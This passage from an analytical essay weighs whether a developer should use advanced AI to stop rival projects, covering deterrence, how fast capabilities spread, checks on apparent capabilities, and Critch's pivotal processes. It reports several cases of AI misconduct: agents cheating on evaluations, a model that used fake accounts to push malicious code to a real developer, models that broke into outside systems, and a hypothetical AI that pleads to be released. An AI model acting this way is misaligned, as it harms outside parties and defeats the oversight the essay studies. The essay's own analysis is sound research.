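In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. They expect the sabotage to begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to pursue superintelligence alone.

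On this view, a developer that can stop everyone else has also learned that deterrence failed, because somebody should have derailed its project long before then. The developer would need to know why nobody did.

Perhaps nobody noticed the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to see one another's progress, which is harder than its supporters admit. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* predicts that people will only recognise in hindsight when AI became decisive. This should worry the developer, because a careless project might escape notice too, and an AI sent to shut down every project can't shut down one it doesn't find.

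The rivals may instead have tried and failed, or seen that they would fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Such resistance would also count against the developer's own plan, since projects that can resist a government's sabotage may also resist the developer's, unless the developer's AI is much better than anything the government has.

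Or the rivals may have been able to stop the project but decided that trying was too risky. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear war. There is also no single moment at which normal AI development becomes a bid for dominance, so a developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

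This decision depends heavily on how sure the rival is. Let q be the chance that the project will lead to domination if left alone, s the chance that a strike would prevent it, D the harm of being dominated and W the expected harm from the war that the strike might start. The rival should strike if

s × q × D > W

Suppose D is 100, W is 20 and s is 50 per cent. A rival that puts q at 30 per cent expects a strike to avoid a harm of 15, which is less than W, so it does nothing. If it becomes convinced that q is 60 per cent, the expected harm avoided rises to 30 and it strikes. A developer may therefore be safe because its rivals have doubts. Those doubts disappear once it uses the capability to threaten them or starts an act that takes weeks, so deterrence that seemed to have failed might still take effect at that point.

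Wildeford and Delaney object more broadly that AI lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim knows who launched it and can still retaliate from submarines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is wrong because MAIM relies on pre-emption, as in American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, and doesn't require retaliation or proof of who was responsible. They propose that states treat fully automated AI research as a red line. The policy analyst David Abecassis had argued that such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a developer with the capability learns almost nothing about its rivals' resolve, because they had no time to show it.

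Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because it loses the programme whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state determined to continue, because it has to spend money on protection and its behaviour warns everyone else. That seems right, but delaying a determined state is much less than most people hope for from deterrence. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and that its uncertainties encourage miscalculation.

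*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that stability would require each side to be able to see enough of the other's AI development and to sabotage it. The fragility of data centres keeps the major powers in check if all of them can stop every project, but it gives a developer something close to a decisive strategic advantage if no one else can. A developer that has the capability should therefore find out whether others have it too before concluding that it alone can act.

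### How long the sole holder would stay alone

The best public data on how quickly AI abilities spread compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap depends on the test. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and, on its own index of capabilities, four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared individual models and found gaps of 2.2 to 9.8 months. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* measured four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

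Epoch AI measured a wider gap in hacking, the ability that matters most for sabotage, of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested two open-weight models in the summer. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows how fast the ability to attack spreads, but not how such attacks would fare against a company that fought back.

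These gaps are counted from a closed model's release, but a developer with the capability would probably keep its model private. If it waited three months to release it, and open-weight models then took six or seven months to catch up, almost anyone could have the same hacking ability after nine or ten months.

Other leading laboratories would gain the capability sooner. If n rivals each need an average of m months, and each one's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, the average wait for the first of them is m/n. With three rivals averaging six months each, the developer would be alone for two months on average. The chance that it is still alone is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent, after three months and 5 per cent after six.

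Recent discoveries in cryptography suggest that such short periods are realistic. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which parts of internet security depend. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They did not say whether both had found the same weaknesses, but whichever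 company was first able to find such weaknesses, the other could soon do so too.

This is nowhere near a pivotal act, but it resembles the kind of weapon Tyre worries about. Finding a flaw of this sort takes insight more than resources, and somebody could quietly use it to read other people's messages. Everyone also relies on the same few systems. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the American government. They won't publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), and they are restricting access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

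Secrecy can delay others but can't stop them from making the same discovery. The companies more or less acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". They therefore plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. That gives them up to about seven months from the announcement, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up at hacking. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer.

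The companies' response also shows that whoever finds a weakness first can use the time before others find it to make repairs. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an industry letter in August that called this period the "defenders' window" and urged people to use it to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Every repair raises the level of ability the next attacker needs. If the repairs are quick enough, the leader's present level will no longer be sufficient by the time a second developer reaches it. The case for pre-emption remains where a weakness has no known remedy, such as the lack of any defence against nanomachines.

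The first developer able to perform a pivotal act would probably have between a few weeks and three months before another leading laboratory could do the same, and less than a year before the ability was widely available. Theft could end its lead immediately, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. An act that depends on factories or years of experiments would take rivals longer to copy, but it would also take the first developer longer, and rivals would be catching up in the meantime.

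## Whether an apparent capability is real

A developer can have only indirect evidence that it is able to stop every rival project, such as test results, plans that look workable and perhaps assurances from the AI itself. It could have all of this evidence and still lack the capability. Anything it might infer from the capability about timelines, rivals and regulation depends on whether it is right about its own AI.

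In the example of fast and slow takeoff, the capability arose in 2.4 per cent of all possible worlds. Suppose that a developer with a real capability always notices it, and that a developer without one wrongly thinks it has one 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 worlds, 24 contain a real capability and about 49 contain a false appearance of one. The chance that an apparent capability is real is therefore

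24 / (24 + 48.8) ≈ 33%

Scott Alexander's inference is weaker if the capability might not be real. Knowing that a capability is real raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20 to 83 per cent, but seeing an apparent one raises it only to 40 per cent, if false appearances are equally common in worlds with fast and slow takeoffs.

| How often the capability falsely appears | Chance that an apparent capability is real | Chance of fast takeoff, given the appearance |
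|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 33% | 40% |
| 1% | 71% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 81% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the true one. Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, because most positive results can be false even if the test is good. In this example, the developer should think its capability is more likely real than not only if false appearances are rarer than about 2.5 per cent. False appearances are much less of a concern for someone who already expected the capability. If it arises in 72 per cent of worlds, as in the example based on Rob Bensinger's outlook, an apparent capability is real 98 per cent of the time.

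### An AI that asks for its release

Suppose a laboratory keeps its best AI off the internet. The AI argues that a careless rival is weeks away from causing a catastrophe, and that it could prevent this if the laboratory released it. That may be true, but a misaligned AI that wanted to escape would have good reason to say the same thing.

If the laboratory was 90 per cent sure that its AI was aligned, and an aligned AI would make such a plea 5 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 50 per cent of the time, the plea should lower its confidence to

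(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47%

A brilliant argument for release doesn't help much, since a highly persuasive AI could make a false one sound just as good.

An AI that doesn't want to escape can also be wrong about what it can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes its finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways that METR believed people would not think of. 80,000 Hours attributes this to training, in which companies mean to reward an AI for solving a problem but actually reward it for convincing people that it has. Planning a pivotal act is about as hard as a task can be, and nobody can score the plan in advance, so this kind of training could easily produce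 a plan that looks finished but would fail.

Developers use alignment tests to look for worse motives. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher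 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

This rating offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to trust an AI with a pivotal act. The main reason for thinking the AI safe was its limited abilities, and that reason doesn't apply to an AI that can stop every other project.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly and may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Test recognition has already caused a dispute. In a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms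 that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

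In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same ambiguity throughout the field. Companies publish alignment benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Reading a model's written reasoning may help, unless training has also affected what it writes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed it had exposed this reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write only the reasoning that graders like.

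Developers can also underestimate their AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. It is therefore too generous to assume that a developer always notices a real capability. Without that assumption, an apparent capability is less likely to be real. If developers noticed only half of the real capabilities, an apparent one would be real 20 per cent of the time.

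### Corrupted hardware

Even if the AI is honest and its abilities are real, people must still judge whether using it would be good, and the people judging would gain enormous power. Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argues that human brains are untrustworthy on this question. He suggests that humans evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are better than the corrupt people in charge, and to become corrupt once they win. They need not plan this, since they inherited the tendency from ancestors who gained by it. Someone with such a brain will feel that seizing power is righteous whether or not it is, so the feeling is weak evidence.

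Sincerity is weak evidence too. The Alignment Forum's entry *ethical injunction* argues that people who look corrupt have trouble gaining power, and that the best way to avoid looking corrupt is to sincerely believe that you won't be. Evolutionary explanations like this are hard to test, but the practical point requires only that people tend to judge their own cause favourably. A laboratory that has spent years preparing to save the world will find it hard to conclude that it shouldn't.

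Yudkowsky's answer is a rule against cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He deliberately avoided writing "even when it *seems*" to do so, because people would reply that in their case the benefit was real.

Yudkowsky developed the idea six days later in *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it is the right thing to do, because a person who thinks they have found an exception has probably made a mistake. One reason he gives for such rules is the corrupted judgement just described. The other is that some actions are "black swan bets", which occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. He compares justified exceptions to winning lottery tickets, which exist, although nobody can know in advance that they are buying one. Both reasons apply to a pivotal act that relies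 on force, since it would give a few people great power and nobody would have tried anything like it before.

Yudkowsky argues against redoing the calculation with these dangers included and acting if the answer is still yes, because the same brain does the second calculation and may corrupt it too. His example is an unfinished AI with a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably find a reason to make an exception. He admitted that he didn't yet know the mathematics needed to build such an AI. A developer could adopt a similar rule for itself, for example by giving an outside body a veto before anyone knows whether the capability will arise.

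Yudkowsky was not sure any injunction should be absolute, and his example of a hard case happens to resemble a pivotal act. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, but he could not criticise what the saboteurs did. They may have overestimated the danger, as a developer might overestimate its rivals. But they had asked London whether the operation was worth the deaths it would cause, so they did not decide alone.

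Yudkowsky exempted well-designed AIs from the rule because he regarded corruption by power as a biological adaptation that wouldn't appear in their code by itself. This exemption doesn't help with the usual proposals, in which people give orders to a limited AI. His argument is also less reassuring about present systems, since developers train them on human writing instead of programming their motives, and the models may learn human failings from that writing.

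His later interest in pivotal acts may be consistent with the essays. Someone can stop other projects without meaning to rule anyone, and he allowed for extreme cases. But the claim that everyone will die without a pivotal act is also one that a person with corrupted judgement would find convincing.

### Several laboratories judging alone

Careful and unbiased people can still go wrong if each of them can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences or make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too dangerous, but the most optimistic one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which decides the matter for everyone.

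Suppose that five laboratories could each perform a pivotal act that would in fact be harmful, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten laboratories, the probability that at least one makes the mistake is 65 per cent. The probability rises with the number of laboratories, even if none of them becomes more reckless.

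Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act more in line with the view of the whole group. They could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They could discount their own judgement, because a laboratory whose action changes the outcome is probably the one with the most favourable estimate. Or they could defer to a vote or an institution. If at least three of the five laboratories had to agree, the chance of a harmful act would fall from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

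Requiring a vote can block a good act. If five laboratories each have an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising that the act is good, at least one will do so 99 per cent of the time, but a majority will only 68 per cent of the time, and all five only 8 per cent. So the case for a vote depends on whether mistaken action or mistaken inaction would be worse, and anyone who expects extinction if nobody acts will worry more about inaction. A laboratory may also vote against the act because the act would shut it down.

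The calculation also assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all five get advice from similar AIs that share a flaw, the laboratories may all be wrong at once. The chance of a harmful act is then about 10 per cent whether or not they vote, and their agreement is no better evidence than one laboratory's opinion.

### Tests and simulations

An AI that found an unguarded way to stop all rival projects would have good reason to suspect a test. Developers can stage thousands of such opportunities, while a real one might occur once or never. If there were 999 tests for every real opportunity and the AI couldn't tell them apart, each would have a one in a thousand chance of being real.

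Developers would like an AI to behave equally well in tests and in real situations, partly because it may mistake a real situation for a test and do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet.

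The incidents also show how much a developer's interpretation matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, that Anthropic's letter to Congress blamed the configuration error and not misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

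People have a similar reason to doubt that they are in a uniquely important position. The philosopher William MacAskill argued this in a 2019 online essay and then in a paper, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He uses "hinge of history", a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, for the most influential time ever, when an altruist's resources can do the most good. If humanity lasts a million centuries, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most influential is one in a million. Raising that chance to 10 per cent for the present century would take evidence about 110,000 times more likely if this century were the most influential than if it were not. MacAskill doubted that the arguments for the present century were nearly that strong, because clever people often make mistakes in long chains of reasoning. He added that people's ability to influence the future has tended to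 grow with their knowledge, so later generations may be better placed than this one.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected that the decisive time is more likely to come early, so it is wrong to spread the probability evenly over all the centuries. The rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, shows how much this matters. If humanity has existed for 3,000 centuries without a decisive event, the rule gives about a one in 3,000 chance of one in the next century. To raise that chance to 10 per cent, the evidence has to be only about 330 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments in a published reply and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

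There is also direct evidence that this period is unusual. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and long-run growth, pointed out that the world economy can't keep growing at 2 per cent a year for long by historical standards. After 8,200 years it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy has only roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms. A tiny starting probability doesn't always justify doubt, either. Someone who checks a winning lottery ticket several times should believe the result, even though the odds were one in many millions, because misreading the same ticket repeatedly is rarer still. Nor does a pivotal capability require the present to be the *most* influential time. So the better lesson from MacAskill's argument is that a developer can believe evidence of a pivotal capability, but only if such evidence would very rarely appear without the capability.

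Another possibility is that the developer's whole world is a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. If a fraction f of civilisations run such simulations, and each of those runs N simulated histories on average, the simulated share of histories is

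fN / (fN + 1)

With f at 1 per cent and N at 10,000, the share is about 99 per cent. Simulators might also be especially interested in the first developers of superintelligence, in which case somebody who seems about to decide the future has more reason than most people to suspect that they are simulated. Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation, since either of the other two possibilities may be true instead. One can also doubt whether people in an apparently real world should reason as if they were drawn at random from all such observers.

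Even a developer who took seriously the idea that it might be in a simulation might not need to change its decision much. If only the real world has a long future to save or lose, a high chance of being in a simulation reduces the expected benefit of a good act and the expected harm of a disastrous one in the same proportion. Immediate harm may not shrink this way, because simulated people might suffer too. So an act that certainly hurts people nearby for the sake of the distant future looks worse as a simulation becomes more likely. A mistake about the AI's abilities or motives is a much more practical worry, partly because people can do something to detect it.

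### Checks that stop short of the act

The developer can be more confident that a capability is real if it passes a test that real capabilities usually pass and false ones usually fail. Suppose a real capability passes 90 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent. Passing then multiplies the odds that the capability is real by nine, which would raise a 33 per cent chance to 82 per cent. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise it to about 98 per cent.

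The most direct tests try a small part of the act. An AI that can supposedly defeat every computer defence could attack a copy of the developer's own network while skilled engineers defend it. One that has designed nanomachines could first provide a single simple device, which people would build and examine in a sealed laboratory. These tests can expose an AI that exaggerates, but they can't show that an act would succeed against people worldwide who had years to adapt. A developer should write down beforehand which results would change its mind, because after a failure it will be tempted to blame the test.

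If the AI asks to be released, the developer can check its factual claims and offer it other ways to help. For example, if it warns that a rival is about to cause a catastrophe, someone can contact the rival or ask a government to investigate. The AI could also prepare evidence for officials without leaving its sealed environment. An AI that rejects every remedy except release gives the developer a reason to suspect it. But a deceptive AI might accept the alternatives and wait, so cooperation is weaker evidence than refusal.

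The checks should not all share the same weakness. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked, and it discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. That is reassuring, but Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search's first stage, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect both the behaviour and the search for it. A developer could reduce this problem by also using another company's AI and people who know what to look for.

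Outside judges who would gain no power from the act could help counter the human bias. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists don't have to trust their conclusions and can tell which evaluators are good. But a developer close to a pivotal capability would have strong reasons for secrecy. Anthropic has already redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A small group with full access could see more, though the public would then have to trust the group.

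How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. If acting on a real capability would do good G, and acting on a false one would do harm H, the developer should act only if

p × G > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the capability is real. At 33 per cent, the good has to be at least twice as large as the harm. After one passed test, at 82 per cent, it has to be only about a quarter as large. Checking takes time, though, and a developer whose closest rival is a few weeks behind may have time for the first test but not the second.

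## Whether one developer or many institutions should act

A developer confident that it could stop other projects would still have to decide whether doing so was its job. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that it was not, and that a company does harm merely by planning to stop them.

### The three-step argument

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch set out an argument that he kept hearing:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
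2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end, and it will kill everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepted the first step and all of the second, except that he thought "the world", not the first group, would be allowing the other projects to continue. If the world is responsible for stopping them, the third step no longer follows, because someone other than the first group could do it. He expected a company close to AGI to develop other startling capabilities first. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and the outsiders could help bring about regulation.

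He did not object to destroying hardware as such. He thought humanity should have a way to shut down computers in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or a reckless state building one. He objected only to AGI developers being the ones planning to build that shutdown system.

Critch is right about the logic. The first two steps show that somebody has to stop the other projects, and the third needs the further premise that nobody else will do so in time. But many of the people he was criticising believe that premise. One commenter said they were simply more pessimistic about persuading governments, not committing a fallacy, and that calling the problem the UN's job doesn't help someone who can't make the UN care. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other, so a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this suggestion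 because the debate had mostly presented the two as alternatives.

### Harm before the act

A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people willing to do that, or at least to work alongside those who are. Critch expected such people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop cooperating with the company. He also expected them to distrust one another as the company grew and new employees questioned the plan. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

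Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals would find out too. They would then have reason to fear for their property, and even for their safety if the attack went wrong. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because an employee who will break the law for the greater good might one day steal the AI and use it against the company.

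John Wentworth thought that this list, even if accurate, didn't settle whether to aim for a unilateral act or a joint one, because Critch had not compared how much each aim would reduce the chance of extinction. Wentworth believed that a unilateral act was easier by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how other people would react, but he gave no calculation to support this.

Other readers doubted that the intention would matter much. One said that developers already had more than enough reasons to race. Another argued that any organisation with an aligned AGI would ask it for advice, and that a good AGI would persuade the organisation to act only if the act was good, whatever the organisation had originally intended. This assumes the organisation can trust the advice. It also overlooks the years of hiring and preparation before there was an AGI to consult, when most of the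 harms Critch described would happen.

### The race game

In *Claim*, an EA Forum post, yefreitor used a small game to examine how the prospect of a pivotal act affects racing. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. Building one AI causes an existential catastrophe with probability p. Both developers value a catastrophe at −1 and the present situation at 0. A safe AI is worth u₁ to the developer that builds it and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other.

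If only one developer races, it can expect

(1 − p) × u₁ − p

and the other can expect the same with u₂ in place of u₁. If both race, the result depends on what the winner can do. Suppose first that a safe AI lets the winner control all later AI development. Only one AI is ever built, and each developer has an even chance of being the builder, so each can expect

(1 − p) × (u₁ + u₂)/2 − p

Now suppose that the winner can't stop the loser. Both AIs get built, the world has to survive both, and each developer can expect

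(1 − p)² × (u₁ + u₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]

With p at 60 per cent, u₁ at 1 and u₂ at 0, the payoffs to a developer are as follows.

| The developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races, and the winner controls later AI | Rival races, and both AIs get built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.76 |
| Hold back | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Without the prize of control, a developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. With the prize, a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since −0.4 is better than −0.6. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to race, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also an equilibrium for both to hold back, and this one is much better for everybody.

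The lower the risk, the more attractive racing becomes in both versions. Keeping u₁ at 1 and u₂ at 0 gives these outcomes:

| Chance that an AI causes a catastrophe | Winner controls later AI | Both AIs get built |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both race | Both race |
| 33% to 50% | Both race | One races and the other holds back |
| Above 50% | Both race or both hold back | Both hold back |

Mutual restraint can survive a small chance of the rival racing by mistake, although yefreitor's post concludes that it never can. In the example with p at 60 per cent, restraint remains the better choice as long as that chance is below 50 per cent, so the developers need some trust in each other but not certainty.

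The prize makes racing tempting because the winner stops the loser's AI, so a second racer doesn't add a second risk. This is also the benefit defenders of pivotal acts have in mind. If both developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent when the winner can stop the loser and 84 per cent when it can't. The game therefore supports Critch if developers would otherwise hold back, and supports his opponents if developers would race anyway. The temptation is probably stronger than the game suggests, because control over all later AI should make winning more valuable, and yefreitor kept the value of winning the same in both versions.

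The outcome also depends on trust in a more elaborate model described in the newsletter Import AI (2026). When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium "races to ruin". With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, much like the two equilibria above. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. These models make Critch's worry about fear among rivals more serious, since a company known to be planning an attack lowers the trust on which restraint depends. Import AI concludes that companies need ways to share information about their progress and to verify what the others say.

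### Pivotal processes and the AI immune system

In his second post, Critch keeps the goal of a large change in humanity's direction but no longer relies on a single actor to achieve it. He
 describes a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work of reaching a pivotal outcome, the changed state of the world.

His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. The devices would do this with electromagnetic pulses produced without nuclear explosions. If one institution built the system and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed the devices, installed them in their own territories and secured their own networks, it would be a pivotal process. Critch thought this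 would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would alarm others by trying to change everything alone. He admitted that it would require solving many coordination problems, and he did not predict success.

Yudkowsky complained that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and his complaint applies well to the devices. Somebody has to decide which computers to disable, including those in countries that never agreed to the system. Yudkowsky suspected that this would need something like a world dictatorship. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

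A commenter who had worked professionally on hardware and software systems thought people exaggerate how easily a clever attacker can break into a well-designed machine. For example, the monitoring computers could send warnings in a rigid format to an isolated supervisor, and a person could review each one. He worried more that the system would be bad at recognising a rogue AI, since nobody knows what one looks like from outside. It might miss a real one, or attack an innocent company in another country.

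Another commenter saw only four possibilities for such a detector. An inaccurate detector will shut down harmless computers if it acts on weak evidence, and miss dangerous AIs if it requires strong evidence. An accurate detector will fall behind as AI changes unless people keep updating it, and every update gives attackers a new way in. Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If it monitored 100 million servers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would attack about 100 harmless servers annually.

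A single developer that had to police the world's computers would face all of these problems too, and would have fewer people to notice its mistakes, so dividing the work isn't what causes them. The example mainly shows that a process can be as coercive as an act. Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system he proposed would be enough, and one reader replied that this question was the hard part. It is clear how a world without the necessary chips would be safe from AGI, but nobody had described an equally clear outcome that a process could plausibly reach.

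### Bensinger's case for keeping both options

Rob Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to restrict themselves to them. He guessed that something more local and discrete would be necessary, and he was reluctant to rule out any options because the problem already seemed extremely hard. He also worried that plans with many participants obscure the step that is supposed to save the world, which makes their flaws harder to see. Committees, he feared, would also slow down projects that might otherwise succeed.

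The force of his concern about complexity depends on how many of the parts must succeed. Suppose ten institutions each have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing their share. If the plan needs all ten, it succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. If any seven are enough, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time, more often than a single institution with the same reliability. Securing networks is partly like the plan that needs only seven, because every secure network helps. Preventing anyone from training a dangerous AI is more like the plan that needs all ten, since one country's refusal may be enough to spoil it.

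Bensinger also distinguished between making a developer safer and making the world safer. A developer that renounces pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the world may not become less likely to suffer one. Similarly, when American regulators restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. He expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, and feared that extra procedures would either make them too late or lead them to spend less time on alignment.

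Critch could answer that a developer rushing to act before its rivals may also spend less time on alignment. But Bensinger mostly objected to making pivotal acts a socially unacceptable subject. People can study them, and even conclude that one might be necessary, without founding a company to carry one out. Alexander's reply to Critch also allowed for this distinction.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

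Gain-of-function research gives viruses or other biological agents new properties, some of which make them more dangerous. In April 2022, two years into a pandemic, Wentworth pointed out that the world had not banned it, even though there were ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. He asked why demonstrations of AI should work any better. He thought AI would be harder to regulate than gain-of-function research, because everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry profits from the virus research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and offered to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch then managed something similar for AI.

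Some readers thought the comparison was unfair because a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten states directly, while dangerous viruses mainly threaten individuals. Others answered that COVID-19 had put both the US and Chinese governments under severe strain. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit, though perhaps not much, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development over the past year. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

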